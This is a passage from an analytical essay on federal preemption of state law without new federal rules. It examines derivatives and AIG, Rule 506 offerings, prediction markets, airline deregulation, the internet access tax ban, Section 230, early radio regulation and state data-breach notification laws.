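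The OCC has also acted against an Illinois law that bans certain card fees on the tax and tip portions of a purchase. It issued a rule and an order in April 2026 without first inviting public comment, and nine merchant trade associations have sued, according to National Law Review's *Merchants File Separate Lawsuits Challenging OCC and NCUA Actions* (2026). Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, argues that preemption helps small banks too because technology lets them serve customers in many states, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC's Gould defends agency actions on federal exemption, charter approvals* (2026).

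Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* that critics say the OCC is reviving an approach Congress curtailed after the crisis. The critics have a point, but the new rules are much narrower because they displace particular state laws on interest and fees, whereas the 2004 rule exempted national banks from most state mortgage law. Dodd-Frank's limits on preemption also give states better grounds for a challenge than they had in 2004.

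Congress is considering another change to its 1980 law, which overrides state limits on mortgage rates and also lets a state-chartered bank charge out-of-state borrowers the rates its home state allows. A state can opt out of the second provision for loans to its own residents, as Colorado and Oregon recently did, but a House bill, H.R. 7866, would remove that choice. NewsBreak's *18 State Attorneys General Urge Congress to Preserve States' Lending Rate Opt-Out* (2026) reports that the attorneys general wrote to House leaders on November 9 to oppose the bill. They warned that online lenders could work with out-of-state banks to charge borrowers more than their own states allow.

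## What followed when derivatives and private offerings left state control?

National banks that were exempt from state mortgage laws still had a federal regulator with some rules on lending, but two other financial products had less federal oversight. A 1996 law ended state review of many private securities sales, which no federal agency reviews either. A 2000 law exempted most privately negotiated derivatives from federal regulators' oversight and state gambling laws. Derivatives did far more damage than private securities sales, although scholars still dispute how much of that damage the law caused.

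### How a credit default swap works

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. A credit default swap is a derivative that pays out if a borrower defaults. Suppose a company has issued a $100,000 bond. An investor agrees to pay a dealer $2,000 a year for five years, and the dealer promises to cover the loss if the company defaults. The company defaults in the third year, and the bond's price falls to $30,000. The dealer owes the investor $70,000, for which the investor has paid at most $6,000.

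For an investor who owns the bond, the swap works like insurance. Investors who don't own the bond can also buy a swap as a bet on the company's failure, and any number of them can make the same bet. Stout (2011) points out in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* that if four parties each sell a swap on the same $100,000 bond, they could lose $400,000 between them. A seller also collects fees for years before it has to pay anything, so it may be tempted to sell many swaps and set nothing aside.

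### What Congress did in 2000

For a long time, courts would not enforce pure bets of this kind. Under a common-law rule that Stout describes, at least one party had to be using the contract to protect itself against a risk it already faced. States also banned bucket shops, which let customers bet on prices without buying anything. Federal law later confined most speculation in commodity derivatives to organized exchanges, whose members guaranteed one another's trades. When banks began trading interest-rate swaps privately in the 1980s, they worried that a party that lost money would call the contract an illegal wager and refuse to pay.

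In 1992 Congress let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main federal regulator of derivatives, exempt swaps from federal commodities law. State gambling and bucket-shop laws would not apply to the swaps it exempted. The CFTC granted the exemption in 1993. Five years later its new chair, Brooksley Born, raised the possibility of regulating swaps. The industry lobbied against this, and Congress limited the CFTC's power to write such rules.

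The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 went further by excluding most financial derivatives from federal commodities law if banks, companies, investment funds or wealthy individuals negotiated them privately. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could still pursue fraud in swaps based on securities, but it could not make anyone register or report them. States could not apply their gambling or bucket-shop laws to the excluded derivatives, though they could still enforce general laws against fraud. This comes close to Nash's intentional null preemption, although federal agencies still supervised many of the firms that traded swaps.

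Congress said that legal certainty would reduce risk to the financial system. That was a sensible reason to make swaps enforceable, since a market could panic if nobody knew which contracts were binding, but it didn't justify stopping regulators from requiring sellers to set aside money to cover what they might owe.

### Could states have treated swaps as insurance?

The act's preemption clause covered gambling and bucket-shop laws but did not mention insurance law. A state could therefore have argued that a company selling protection against default was an insurer and had to hold reserves. New York was the obvious state to make this argument because it already had a law governing bond insurers.

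In 2000, New York's insurance department issued an opinion that a credit default swap was not insurance if the buyer could collect without having suffered a loss, according to notes of an interview that Eric Dinallo, who later ran the department, gave to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). Standard swaps paid out whether or not the buyer owned the bond, so the opinion left most of the market outside insurance regulation. Other states did not intervene. Dinallo told the commission that the swaps unit of the insurance company American International Group (AIG) had in effect been a bond insurer without regulation or capital.

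The department reversed itself in September 2008, days after the government rescued AIG. It announced that from January 2009 only licensed bond insurers could sell swaps in New York to buyers who held the underlying security (Simpson Thacher, *New York State to Regulate Certain Credit Default Swaps as Insurance*, 2008). In November it shelved the plan because federal regulators were preparing their own.

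The commission's final report concluded that deregulation had "barred" state insurance supervisors from regulating AIG's swaps. This is too strong, because New York thought in 2008 that it had the power to regulate them, and nothing in the preemption clause contradicted that view. The industry could have argued that treating swaps as insurance would defeat Congress's aim of legal certainty, but no state regulated them, so no court had reason to decide. AIG had also based much of its swaps business in London, where a New York rule might not have reached it. Federal law probably discouraged the states from acting, but New York's own opinion did at least as much to keep insurance law out of the market.

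### The market's growth and AIG's collapse

The commission found that the total face value of privately traded derivatives grew from $95 trillion in 2000 to $672 trillion in 2008. The value of the bonds and loans covered by credit default swaps rose from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007.

These figures exaggerate the sums at risk. When a dealer sells a swap and buys a matching one to protect itself, the count includes both. The commission also found that the cost of replacing all outstanding derivatives at market prices rose from $3.2 trillion to $20.3 trillion.

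The figures are also weaker evidence against the 2000 act than they first appear. Stout cites an official estimate of $12.1 trillion for 1994 and a count of $88 trillion for the end of 1999. These figures may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that the market grew about sevenfold in the five or so years before the act and sevenfold again in the eight years after it. Stout could reply that the 1993 exemption had already freed interest-rate swaps, which made up most of the early market. Credit default swaps did most of their growing later.

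AIG's London-based unit, AIG Financial Products, sold protection on about half a trillion dollars of debt, some of it backed by subprime mortgages. *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (ThinkAdvisor, 2011), citing the commission's findings, reports that the unit sold another $36 billion of swaps in 2005. AIG did not have to put up collateral at the start, but many of its contracts required it to do so later if the debt lost value or AIG's credit rating fell. In 2007 Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion in collateral. More demands followed as mortgage securities lost value, and by September 2008 AIG could not meet them. The government committed more than $180 billion to its rescue and eventually recovered all it had paid out.

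### Was the 2000 act to blame?

Stout argues that the act was the main cause of the 2008 crisis because it removed a limit on speculation that had worked for centuries. U.S. subprime mortgages totaled only $1.3 trillion in 2007. Stout reasons that even if every one had become worthless, the losses could not have brought down the financial system unless derivatives had multiplied them.

*Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (Stout, 2009) had already proposed bringing back the old common-law rule, and three critics replied in the same magazine. One of them, the finance professor Jean Helwege, argued that Washington Mutual, Lehman Brothers and several other firms lost their money on mortgages and mortgage securities, so they would have been in trouble even if AIG had never sold a swap. Falling house prices would also have hurt builders, shops and many others. The housing crash cost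 far more than the value of subprime loans, which weakens Stout's comparison with the subprime market.

The economist Craig Pirrong made the most damaging objection, that most buyers of AIG's mortgage swaps were banks protecting securities they already held. The old rule allowed such hedging, so courts would have enforced the contracts. Pirrong added that without AIG the banks would have borne the losses and might have needed their own rescue. Stout answered that AIG and Goldman had bet on bonds that neither owned, which is hard to reconcile with Pirrong's account of the buyers. If Pirrong is right about most buyers, losing the states' gambling laws made little difference to AIG.

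Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that AIG's failure would have spread to other firms at all. Goldman, which had bought $12.9 billion of protection from AIG, said its losses would have been negligible because it held collateral and had insured itself against AIG's default. But Goldman was unusually well prepared. The critics also disagree about what would have happened, because Pirrong's argument about the banks relies on the view, held by the officials who arranged the rescue, that AIG's failure would have brought down other firms.

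The commission's majority blamed a wider range of causes. Its conclusions, reprinted by Insurance Journal (2011), begin with AIG's own risk management, which let it sell enormous numbers of swaps without reserves or hedges. AIG had also chosen a weak supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which did not understand the risks or realize that it was responsible for the swaps unit. But the commission also found that the failure was possible because deregulation had removed requirements to hold capital and post collateral.

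*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) describes a second large bet on real estate that AIG made in addition to its swaps. The company lent out securities belonging to its insurance companies and put the proceeds into mortgage investments, losing at least $21 billion. State officials supervised those insurance companies, so insurance regulation alone would not have guaranteed safety.

The 2000 act probably made AIG's collapse much larger, because a capital requirement would have made it too expensive for the company to sell so many swaps. The argument that the act was the main cause of the whole crisis is weak. The states had never required swap sellers to hold reserves either, since gambling laws contain no such requirement. Born's CFTC was the most likely source of such a rule.

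### What Dodd-Frank changed

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act divided the regulation of swaps between the CFTC and the SEC. Standard swaps generally must go through a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. Dealers must register, hold capital and report their trades. Stout welcomed these rules but worried that exemptions would weaken them, since the CFTC can decide which swaps need clearing.

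The act forbids states to regulate swaps as insurance, which closed the route that New York had considered in 2008. States therefore have less authority over swaps than they had before the crisis, but a federal rule now serves as a ceiling where there had been something close to a regulatory vacuum.

### Private offerings under Rule 506

A company selling securities to the public must register them with the SEC and disclose information about its business. The SEC checks the disclosures but does not judge whether the investment is good. Officials in many states also judged the investment itself under "blue sky" laws and could block an offering they considered unfair.

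The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 ended state review for securities on national exchanges and for private offerings under the SEC's Rule 506. Rule 506 let a company that did not advertise raise any amount without registering. The company could sell to any number of "accredited" investors, who at the time needed an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, and to up to 35 others who understood the risks. It only had to send the SEC a short notice after the first sale. States could still require a copy of the notice, charge a fee and prosecute fraud, but they could not demand changes to an offering before sales began.

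Whether this is a vacuum depends on what the states' review was for. Nash reasons that if it served the same purpose as federal disclosure rules, Congress merely chose one regulatory tool over another. But Rule 506 investors don't benefit from federal registration either, so the argument is much stronger for exchange-listed shares than for private offerings. Supporters of the 1996 act reply that wealthy and experienced investors can look after themselves, but an income of $200,000 is a poor test of whether someone can.

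Companies valued the change. Vladimir Ivanov and Scott Bauguess, economists at the SEC, found in 2013 that more than nine in ten offerings under the SEC's main set of private-sale exemptions used Rule 506. Many of these offerings were small enough to use other exemptions that left state review in place, and the economists inferred that companies chose Rule 506 to avoid that review. In 2018 issuers reported raising about $1.7 trillion under Rule 506, more than in all registered offerings. Much of that money went to hedge funds and other investment funds rather than to businesses that make or sell things, and some of it would have been raised without the change.

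The evidence on fraud is less complete. State regulators have repeatedly listed private offerings among the most common subjects of their enforcement cases. Medical Capital, a California company that said it financed medical bills, raised about $2.2 billion from some 20,000 investors by selling notes in private offerings before the SEC sued it for fraud in 2009. States could still act, and Massachusetts brought a case the next year against a brokerage that had sold the notes, but by then investors had lost much of their money.

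None of this measures the rate of fraud, and a market this large will produce many cases under any law. State officials also might not have stopped the worst offerings, because many states had themselves exempted private sales from full review before 1996. Unlike Rule 506, however, those exemptions often excluded sellers with a record of fraud. Nash cites a 1998 warning that people with disciplinary records could use this gap.

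State regulators asked Congress to restore their authority. An early Senate version of Dodd-Frank would have let states review any Rule 506 offering that the SEC had not reviewed within 120 days. Start-up investors objected that this would delay small companies, and Congress dropped the idea. The final act gave the SEC one year to exclude sellers with certain convictions or sanctions. It also stopped investors from counting the value of their homes toward the $1 million test.

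The SEC took three years instead of one to bar these sellers from using Rule 506. The ban, adopted on July 10, 2013, applied only to misconduct after it took effect. Sellers had only to disclose earlier misconduct. On the same day, carrying out a 2012 law, the SEC let companies advertise private offerings to the public if they sold only to accredited investors and took reasonable steps to check that the buyers qualified. The ban fixed an obvious fault 17 years after Congress had displaced the states, but advertising gave dishonest sellers a new way to find customers.

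### Prediction markets and state gambling law

The question of whether a derivative is a bet has returned with prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. A contract might cost 60 cents and pay $1 if a certain team wins, or nothing if it loses. Kalshi, the largest such company in the United States, operates an exchange licensed by the CFTC and began listing sports contracts in January 2025. It says that these contracts are swaps under federal law and that states therefore cannot apply their gambling laws to them.

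Kalshi relies on a provision that gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over certain derivatives, including swaps traded on exchanges like its own. The preemption clause of 2000 does not settle the dispute, because it protects transactions that Congress or the CFTC has placed outside ordinary commodities regulation, and Kalshi's contracts trade on a regulated exchange.

The Third Circuit accepted this argument in April 2026 and stopped New Jersey from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. The court held that the company was likely to show that federal law preempted those laws (Porter, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win*, the key step was defining the subject narrowly, as trading on federally licensed exchanges rather than sports gambling in general.

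Three other federal appeals courts have since sided with the states. In August the Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada because it found that the contracts were sports bets, not swaps, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio and Tennessee. In November the Fourth Circuit ruled two to one for Maryland. Judge Roger Gregory wrote that the state could enforce its laws even if the contracts were swaps, according to The Blaze's *Kalshi loses another circuit ruling* (2026).

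Kalshi's best argument is that Congress expressly preserved state law for trades made off the exchanges, which suggests that it expected federal law alone to govern trades made on them. But Congress wrote those provisions for contracts on things like grain and interest rates, and it probably did not mean to override every state's gambling laws without saying so. It had mentioned gambling laws by name when it displaced them for private swaps in 1992 and 2000.

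If Kalshi won, its customers would still have a regulator in the CFTC, which has rules against manipulation and supervises how exchanges handle customers' money. But the CFTC does not act as a gambling regulator, and Kalshi accepts customers at 18, whereas most states that allow sports betting require them to be 21. City Journal's *The Coming Supreme Court Showdown Over Prediction Markets* notes that the CFTC's own rules prohibit exchanges from listing contracts that involve "gaming". The commission now supports prediction-market companies and has not applied that ban to sports. If the courts displaced state law while the commission kept this policy, nobody would enforce most of the protections that gamblers have elsewhere.

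The conflict has escalated in the past few months. Vladeck (2026) reports in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that the CFTC sued Utah in late October to protect Kalshi, and that Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies a day later. Tupikova (2026) reports in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* that Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia have urged the Supreme Court to hear New Jersey's appeal. Robinhood and Crypto.com, which lost to Nevada, have also filed appeals. Responses in all three cases are due on December 7, 2026, according to Protos' *Supreme Court to decide tax bill for prediction market operators*, and the Court has not yet agreed to hear any of them.

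## Where has preemption without new federal rules worked?

The laws on derivatives and private offerings count against removing state rules without replacing them, but supporters of the idea have better examples. Congress has also barred states from regulating airline fares and taxing internet access, and it has barred state-law claims against websites for what their users post. The airline law has the strongest record. The tax ban seems to have done little harm and little good, and people still dispute whether the benefits of protecting websites have outweighed the harms.

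### Airline fares and routes

From 1938, a federal agency later called the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and what they could charge. GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (2006) reports that new airlines made 79 applications to start service, yet the number of major airlines fell from 16 to 10 by 1974. The board based fares on costs, so airlines had little reason to cut costs. State regulators oversaw airlines that flew only within Texas or California, and those airlines' lower fares helped persuade Congress that competition would work.

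The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out these controls. It also banned state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", as the U.S. Code's *Preemption of authority over prices, routes, and service* now words it. Congress had learned from what Texas and California did, but the ban kept states from trying other approaches. States that owned airports kept their powers as owners, and most flights within Alaska were exempt.

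GAO found that the median round-trip airfare, adjusted for inflation, fell 38%, from $414 in 1980 to $256 in 2005. Fares fell 52% for trips of more than 1,500 miles, but only 13% for trips of 250 miles or less. The average route had 3.5 competing airlines in 2005, up from 2.2. More pairs of cities had air service, though passengers had to change planes more often. According to the Reason Foundation, a think tank that supports deregulation, 88% of Americans had flown by 2017, compared with 63% in 1977.

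Some of the drop in fares would have happened anyway. The average price of flying a mile had been falling since the early 1960s, partly because of jets, and the trend shows no sharp break in 1978. GAO cites two studies that estimated what fares would have been under the old system. One put actual fares 22% lower, and the other put them about 30% lower. A former federal official who had worked on fares objected that both estimates used a cruder formula than the board's own method, so they may exaggerate the savings.

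The gains were also uneven. GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (1996) found that average fares per mile had fallen at airports serving communities of every size, but had risen in parts of the Southeast and Appalachia. Airlines filed for bankruptcy 162 times between 1978 and 2005. When United and US Airways ended their pension plans, workers and retirees lost more than $5 billion in promised benefits. Congress had expected some of this disruption. It subsidized flights to small towns, including about 150 in 2006. It also promised compensation to airline workers who lost their jobs, but never funded it.

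All these figures measure the effects of ending federal fare control, not the effects of banning state rules. The ban probably helped, since a state that set fares or routes could have disrupted a national network, but how much it helped is unknown.

Congress left aviation safety regulation in place, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its rules, which are detailed enough to specify the contents of first-aid kits. Several appeals courts have held that states may not add safety rules, although injured passengers can still sue under state law. The Department of Transportation can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Bullock adds that state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses survived preemption.

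The National Taxpayers Union's *Airline Deregulation at 40* (2018) notes that flying has become much safer since the 1970s. This is good evidence that airlines can compete on price without becoming more dangerous when a strong regulator, the FAA, oversees them, but it doesn't show how they would have behaved without one.

### Passengers stuck on the runway

The ban on state rules eventually blocked a law to protect passengers stuck on grounded planes, a problem Congress had probably not considered in 1978. During an ice storm in February 2007, nine JetBlue planes sat on the ground at New York's Kennedy Airport for six to ten hours. New York responded that August with the first state law on passengers' rights, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court strikes down New York airline passenger rights law* (2008). The law required airlines to provide fresh air, lights, working toilets, food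 and water to passengers who had waited more than three hours on a plane before takeoff.

New York's law took effect on January 1, 2008. On March 25, the Second Circuit held in *Air Transport Ass'n of America v. Cuomo* (2008) that everything the law required was an airline service, so federal law preempted it. New York argued that it was protecting health and safety, but the court found no exception for necessities. It called the law's goals "laudable" but said that only the federal government could enact such a law. At least nine other states had similar bills pending.

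Two other appeals courts had read "service" more narrowly, to cover things like schedules and destinations but not drinks or help with bags. The Second Circuit thought a Supreme Court decision from the month before had ruled out that reading. Whether a state could require drinking water therefore depended on the meaning of one word, which lawmakers in 1978 could hardly have foreseen.

No federal rule required it either. The Department of Transportation asked for comments on the problem in November 2007 and proposed a rule in December 2008. It published the final version on December 30, 2009, and the rule took effect on April 29, 2010, according to the Federal Register (2009). Passengers waited 25 months after the court's decision for the rule to take effect. The law firm Katten noted that a bill in Congress had stalled.

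Long delays continued in the meantime. In August 2009, 47 passengers spent nearly six hours overnight on a plane in Rochester, Minnesota, with only pretzels to eat, according to the law firm Alexander Holburn. New York's law would not have covered them. Minnesota was not among the nine states with bills, and it could not have required better treatment even if it had tried. Passengers did have some protection, since Business Travel News' *DOT Requires Deplaning Option After 3 Hours On Tarmac* reports that the department fined several airlines over the delay.

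The federal rule was stronger than New York's preempted law. It required airlines to let passengers off domestic flights after three hours, with exceptions for safety, security and air traffic control. New York's law had only required airlines to make the wait more bearable. The Washington Times (2009) reported fines of $27,500 per passenger. The Department of Transportation later extended the rule to foreign airlines.

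Nash counts the episode as null preemption. It was accidental because the federal government had the power to regulate and had not decided against doing so. Passengers everywhere ended up better off than New Yorkers had been under their own law. Congress could have spared passengers the wait by letting states regulate ground delays until a federal rule was ready.

### Taxes on internet access

Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998 because it feared that taxes would slow the spread of the internet, as ITIF's *Misinformation in the Internet Tax Freedom Act Debate* (2014) explains. For three years, states and localities could not put new taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on a customer's monthly bill. They also could not single out online sales, so a state could tax a book bought online, but not at a higher rate than the same book in a shop. States had trouble collecting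 sales tax from distant online sellers because of a Supreme Court decision, which had little to do with this act.

States that already taxed internet access could continue. At first 13 did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), but several later dropped the tax. Congress renewed the ban on taxing internet access eight times, once for just 11 days, and used some of the renewals to revise it. In 2004, for example, Congress extended the ban to broadband over telephone lines, which some states had begun taxing as a telecommunications service, and let states tax internet phone calls.

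The ban began as a three-year pause. In February 2016 the Senate voted 75–20 to make it permanent, as The Tax Adviser reported, and President Obama signed the bill. The exemption for older state taxes ended on June 30, 2020.

Estimates of the revenue lost to the federal ban on taxing internet access vary widely. *Congress Should End*, a 2014 paper from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities opposing the ban, estimated the loss at almost $6.5 billion a year in states without an exemption. That figure assumes all of those states would have taxed internet access. The Congressional Research Service doubts this assumption because several exempt states gave up their taxes voluntarily and California passed a similar ban.

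The figures for the exempt states are firmer. Seven of them were collecting about $563 million a year in 2014. The last six expected to lose nearly $1 billion in the 2021 fiscal year, about half of it in Texas, according to Bloomberg Tax's *$1 Billion in Taxes on Internet Access Set to Vanish in July* (2020). These sums are small shares of state budgets. In 2007 GAO cited an estimate that ending the exemption would cost the states then exempt about 0.1% of their tax revenue.

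The exemption also let researchers compare states that taxed access with states that could not. *Has Internet Access Taxation Affected Internet Use?* (Bruce, Deskins and Fox, 2004) examined every state in 1998, 2000 and 2001 and found no evidence that the taxes affected how many people had internet access. A 2006 GAO study found weak evidence that households in taxing states were less likely to buy broadband, but could not separate the effect of the tax from other differences between the states. By the late 2010s, the difference was hard to see. *States Should Be Allowed to Levy Sales Taxes on Internet Access* (Boesen) reports that 80% of American households had an internet subscription, and that the rate was between 78% and 83% in five of the last six taxing states. The rate in the sixth, New Mexico, one of the poorest states, was 72%.

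So the internet spread quickly whether or not it was taxed. Internet providers may have benefited most clearly from the ban, since without it they might have had to deal with thousands of state and local tax authorities.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 grew out of a lawsuit against Prodigy, an early online service. An anonymous user had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a Prodigy message board. In 1995 a New York judge ruled that the firm could sue Prodigy as the publisher of the message, because Prodigy screened what its users posted. A federal court had earlier protected CompuServe, a rival that did not screen posts, from liability. Companies that screened posts therefore faced more legal risk than companies that did not.

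In Section 230, Congress provided that no one may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts. It also protected services that remove offensive material in good faith, and it barred state-law claims inconsistent with either protection. If a reviewer falsely writes on a website that a dentist is a convicted thief, the dentist can sue the reviewer for defamation but not the website, and no state legislature can change that. Section 230 also blocks many federal civil claims. It leaves federal criminal law and copyright law in force, and it does not protect a site for material the site itself created.

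Congress had intended the internet to have federal rules. Another part of the same act made it a crime to expose minors to indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down most of that part in 1997 because it violated the right to free speech, but the protection for websites remained.

Courts soon read Section 230's protection broadly. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to act. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that he could not sue AOL even for leaving up posts it knew about.

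Supporters credit Section 230 with much of the internet's growth. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American companies came to dominate the internet partly because they faced less liability than foreign competitors. This is plausible, since a site with millions of daily posts can't check each one for defamation. But American companies also had more venture capital and a large home market. Section 230 applied to the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare states with and without it, as they could with the access tax.

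Copyright offers a partial comparison. Since 1998, sites that host users' uploads have generally had to remove infringing material after a complaint to be protected from damages. YouTube became enormous under that rule. Large platforms could perhaps have operated under a similar duty for other kinds of harm, although checking who owns a song is usually easier than checking whether an accusation is true.

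The evidence of harm comes mostly from lawsuits. In 2016 the First Circuit threw out a case by three women who said traffickers had advertised them on the website Backpage when they were minors. In 2019 the Second Circuit rejected Matthew Herrick's claims against the dating app Grindr. A former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send hundreds of men to Herrick's home and workplace, and Herrick said Grindr had ignored repeated complaints. Nobody knows how common such cases are. Courts usually dismiss them under Section 230 before examining the facts, and some would have failed even without it.

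Congress narrowed Section 230 in April 2018 to let trafficking victims and state prosecutors pursue websites in some circumstances. Federal agents had already seized Backpage a few days earlier, using criminal laws that Section 230 had never displaced. Craigslist closed its whole personal-ads section because of the new law. Both sides can cite this episode, since victims had waited years for a right to sue, but the new liability also led Craigslist to remove lawful ads.

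Section 230 probably helped sites built on users' posts grow. It is much less clear that these sites needed protection for posts they knew to be harmful.

### What the successes share

Bullock argues that the airline and internet tax laws worked because they were narrow, well understood and deliberately deregulatory. He contrasts them with the AI moratorium proposed in 2025, whose equivalent in 1978 would have been a ban on state laws about airplanes.

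The airline law supports this view, including where it went wrong. In 1978 Congress decided to end fare regulation after forty years' experience with it. It had made no such decision about toilets on stranded planes, and the gap appeared there. The tax ban fits less well. Sales taxes were familiar but the internet was not, and Congress had to revise the ban as the technology changed.

Section 230, which Bullock does not discuss, fits Bullock's test poorly. It covers one kind of legal claim but almost every kind of harm that a post can cause, and Congress passed it before social media existed. Anyone who considers Section 230 a great success should find the test too strict, though critics of the law can reply that it shows what happens when Congress ignores the test.

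A ban can meet Bullock's conditions and still turn out badly, so they are more useful for identifying bad bans than for showing that a ban is safe. The 1980 law on mortgage interest rates was deliberate and displaced a narrow, familiar kind of state rule, yet it helped make subprime lending possible.

Whether preemption works without new federal rules also depends on what the state rules were for. Competition can partly replace state regulation of airfares, because travelers can see the price and choose another airline. A state that can't tax broadband can raise the money from something else. But a state that can't require drinking water on a grounded plane has no substitute for that rule, because passengers already on board can't switch airlines.

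This favors removing economic rules over removing safety rules, but the distinction is imperfect. Limits on mortgage rates and the federal oversight of derivatives that Congress removed in 2000 were both economic rules, yet bad loans and reckless swaps hurt many people who had never signed either kind of contract. A more useful test is whether the people who bear the harm can foresee and avoid it. Air travelers usually can by comparing fares, but Zeran could not because a stranger had posted his phone number.

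Nash's exception for state rules that impose large costs on other states also helps justify the airline law, since one state's control of routes could disrupt connecting flights elsewhere. It is a weaker justification for the tax ban, because a tax on internet access falls mainly on residents of the state that imposes it.

None of the three laws is a clear example of Congress removing safety protections from an industry with no federal safety regulator and getting a good result. Section 230 comes closest, but its record is the most disputed.

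## What did states do when Congress stayed silent?

When Congress has passed no general law on a new technology and has left states free to regulate it, most often states have done so. They regulated commercial email before 2003, and net neutrality after the FCC repealed its own rules. State laws on data breaches and consumer privacy became very similar, but state rules on self-driving cars did not. Companies complain about the cost of the remaining differences, but the best-known estimate of that cost is unreliable.

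### Radio in 1926

Early radio is a borderline case because Congress had regulated it, but too weakly. A 1912 law required every station to have a license from the Commerce Department, but the department could not refuse one, according to the Library of Congress's *Anniversary of the Radio Act of 1927, The Beginning of Broadcast Regulation* (2016). Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, tried to prevent interference by telling stations which frequencies to use and when. In 1925 his department stopped issuing new licenses even though it had no power to refuse them, and broadcasters began buying stations from one another.

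Zenith, a radio manufacturer, was allowed to broadcast from Chicago for only two hours a week. It moved to a frequency reserved for Canada, and in April 1926 a federal court ruled that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover could not punish it, because he could not add to the conditions Congress had written. The Justice Department soon agreed. According to the Federal Judicial Center, broadcasters could then ignore the frequencies, power limits and hours in their licenses. The Supreme Court later wrote in *NBC v. United States* (1943) that almost 200 new stations opened between July 1926 and February 1927, and that existing stations changed frequencies as they pleased.

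A state court in Illinois began to fill the gap. The Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, sued a smaller station, Oak Leaves, for moving close to WGN's frequency and interfering with it. In November 1926, Judge Francis Wilson ruled for WGN, reasoning that a broadcaster that had long used a frequency and built up an audience had something like a property right in it, much as the first user of a stream in the western states has a right to the water. He temporarily ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles from WGN's frequency.

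Three months later, Congress ruled out this approach. The *United States Radio Act of 1927* created the Federal Radio Commission to issue licenses and allowed broadcasters the use of channels "but not the ownership thereof".

In the usual account, which Kirkpatrick summarizes, the airwaves became "a chaotic mess" while Congress delayed. The economist Thomas Hazlett disputed this in a 1990 article. He argued that the Commerce Department had kept order before 1926 by protecting whoever used a frequency first, and that interference spread because the department stopped. In his view, rulings like Wilson's could have restored order, but politicians and established broadcasters preferred licenses that the government controlled.

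Twight objected in *What congressmen knew and when they knew it* that the Illinois ruling came too late to have caused the federal law, since the House had passed its radio bill in March 1926 and the Senate in July. Hazlett (1998) responded to this objection in *Oak Leaves and the origins of the 1927 Radio Act*. Twight's dates are a strong argument against the claim that the ruling prompted Congress to act, but they don't show that courts would have failed to control interference.

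Seven months was too short to find out. Wilson could protect WGN from a station in the Chicago suburbs, but at night radio signals crossed several states, and a court in Iowa might have applied a different rule.

### Data breaches

A data-breach law requires a company that loses people's personal information to notify them of the loss. California passed the first one in 2002, and for more than two years no other state had one in force. Then ChoicePoint, which sells personal data, discovered that it had sold records to criminals. It first notified only Californians, because only California required it to, and officials in other states demanded notice for their residents too. Eight more states' laws took effect in 2005 and 19 in 2006. Alabama passed the last one in 2018. Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, describes the result as a nationwide rule with variations.

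Some of the differences are small but awkward. Alabama gives companies 45 days to notify people of a data breach and South Dakota gives them 60, according to Haynes Boone's *New Alabama and South Carolina Data Breach Laws*. Companies must also notify Alabama's attorney general if a breach affects more than 1,000 residents, and South Dakota's if it affects more than 250. The law of the customer's home state generally applies, so a large company may have to check nearly every state's law after one breach, as Vaaler (2023) points out in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*.

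It is less clear whether the laws protect people. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used identity theft reports that victims sent to the FTC between 2002 and 2009. They compared reports from each state after its law took effect with reports from states that had no law yet, controlling for income, unemployment, other kinds of fraud, and laws that let people freeze their credit reports.

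This comparison would be misleading if states had passed the laws because their identity theft was rising. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft had passed them sooner. Chance seems to have played a large part in the timing. Joe Simitian, who co-wrote California's law, attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and the quirks of a departing senator.

The study found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. It describes this as a fall in theft caused by data breaches, but the FTC's figures cover identity theft of every kind, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. Breaches caused at most 35% of known cases. If the laws affected only those, they must have prevented at least 17% of them:

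6.1% ÷ 35% ≈ 17%

That is a lot to expect, since 44% of identity theft victims in one survey had ignored letters telling them of a breach. The laws may also have worked by pushing companies to improve their security.

The estimate also changed between drafts. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported that a 2008 version of the study found a reduction of only about 2%. A later draft put it at 5.7%, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. The laws probably helped a little, but the study can't establish how much.

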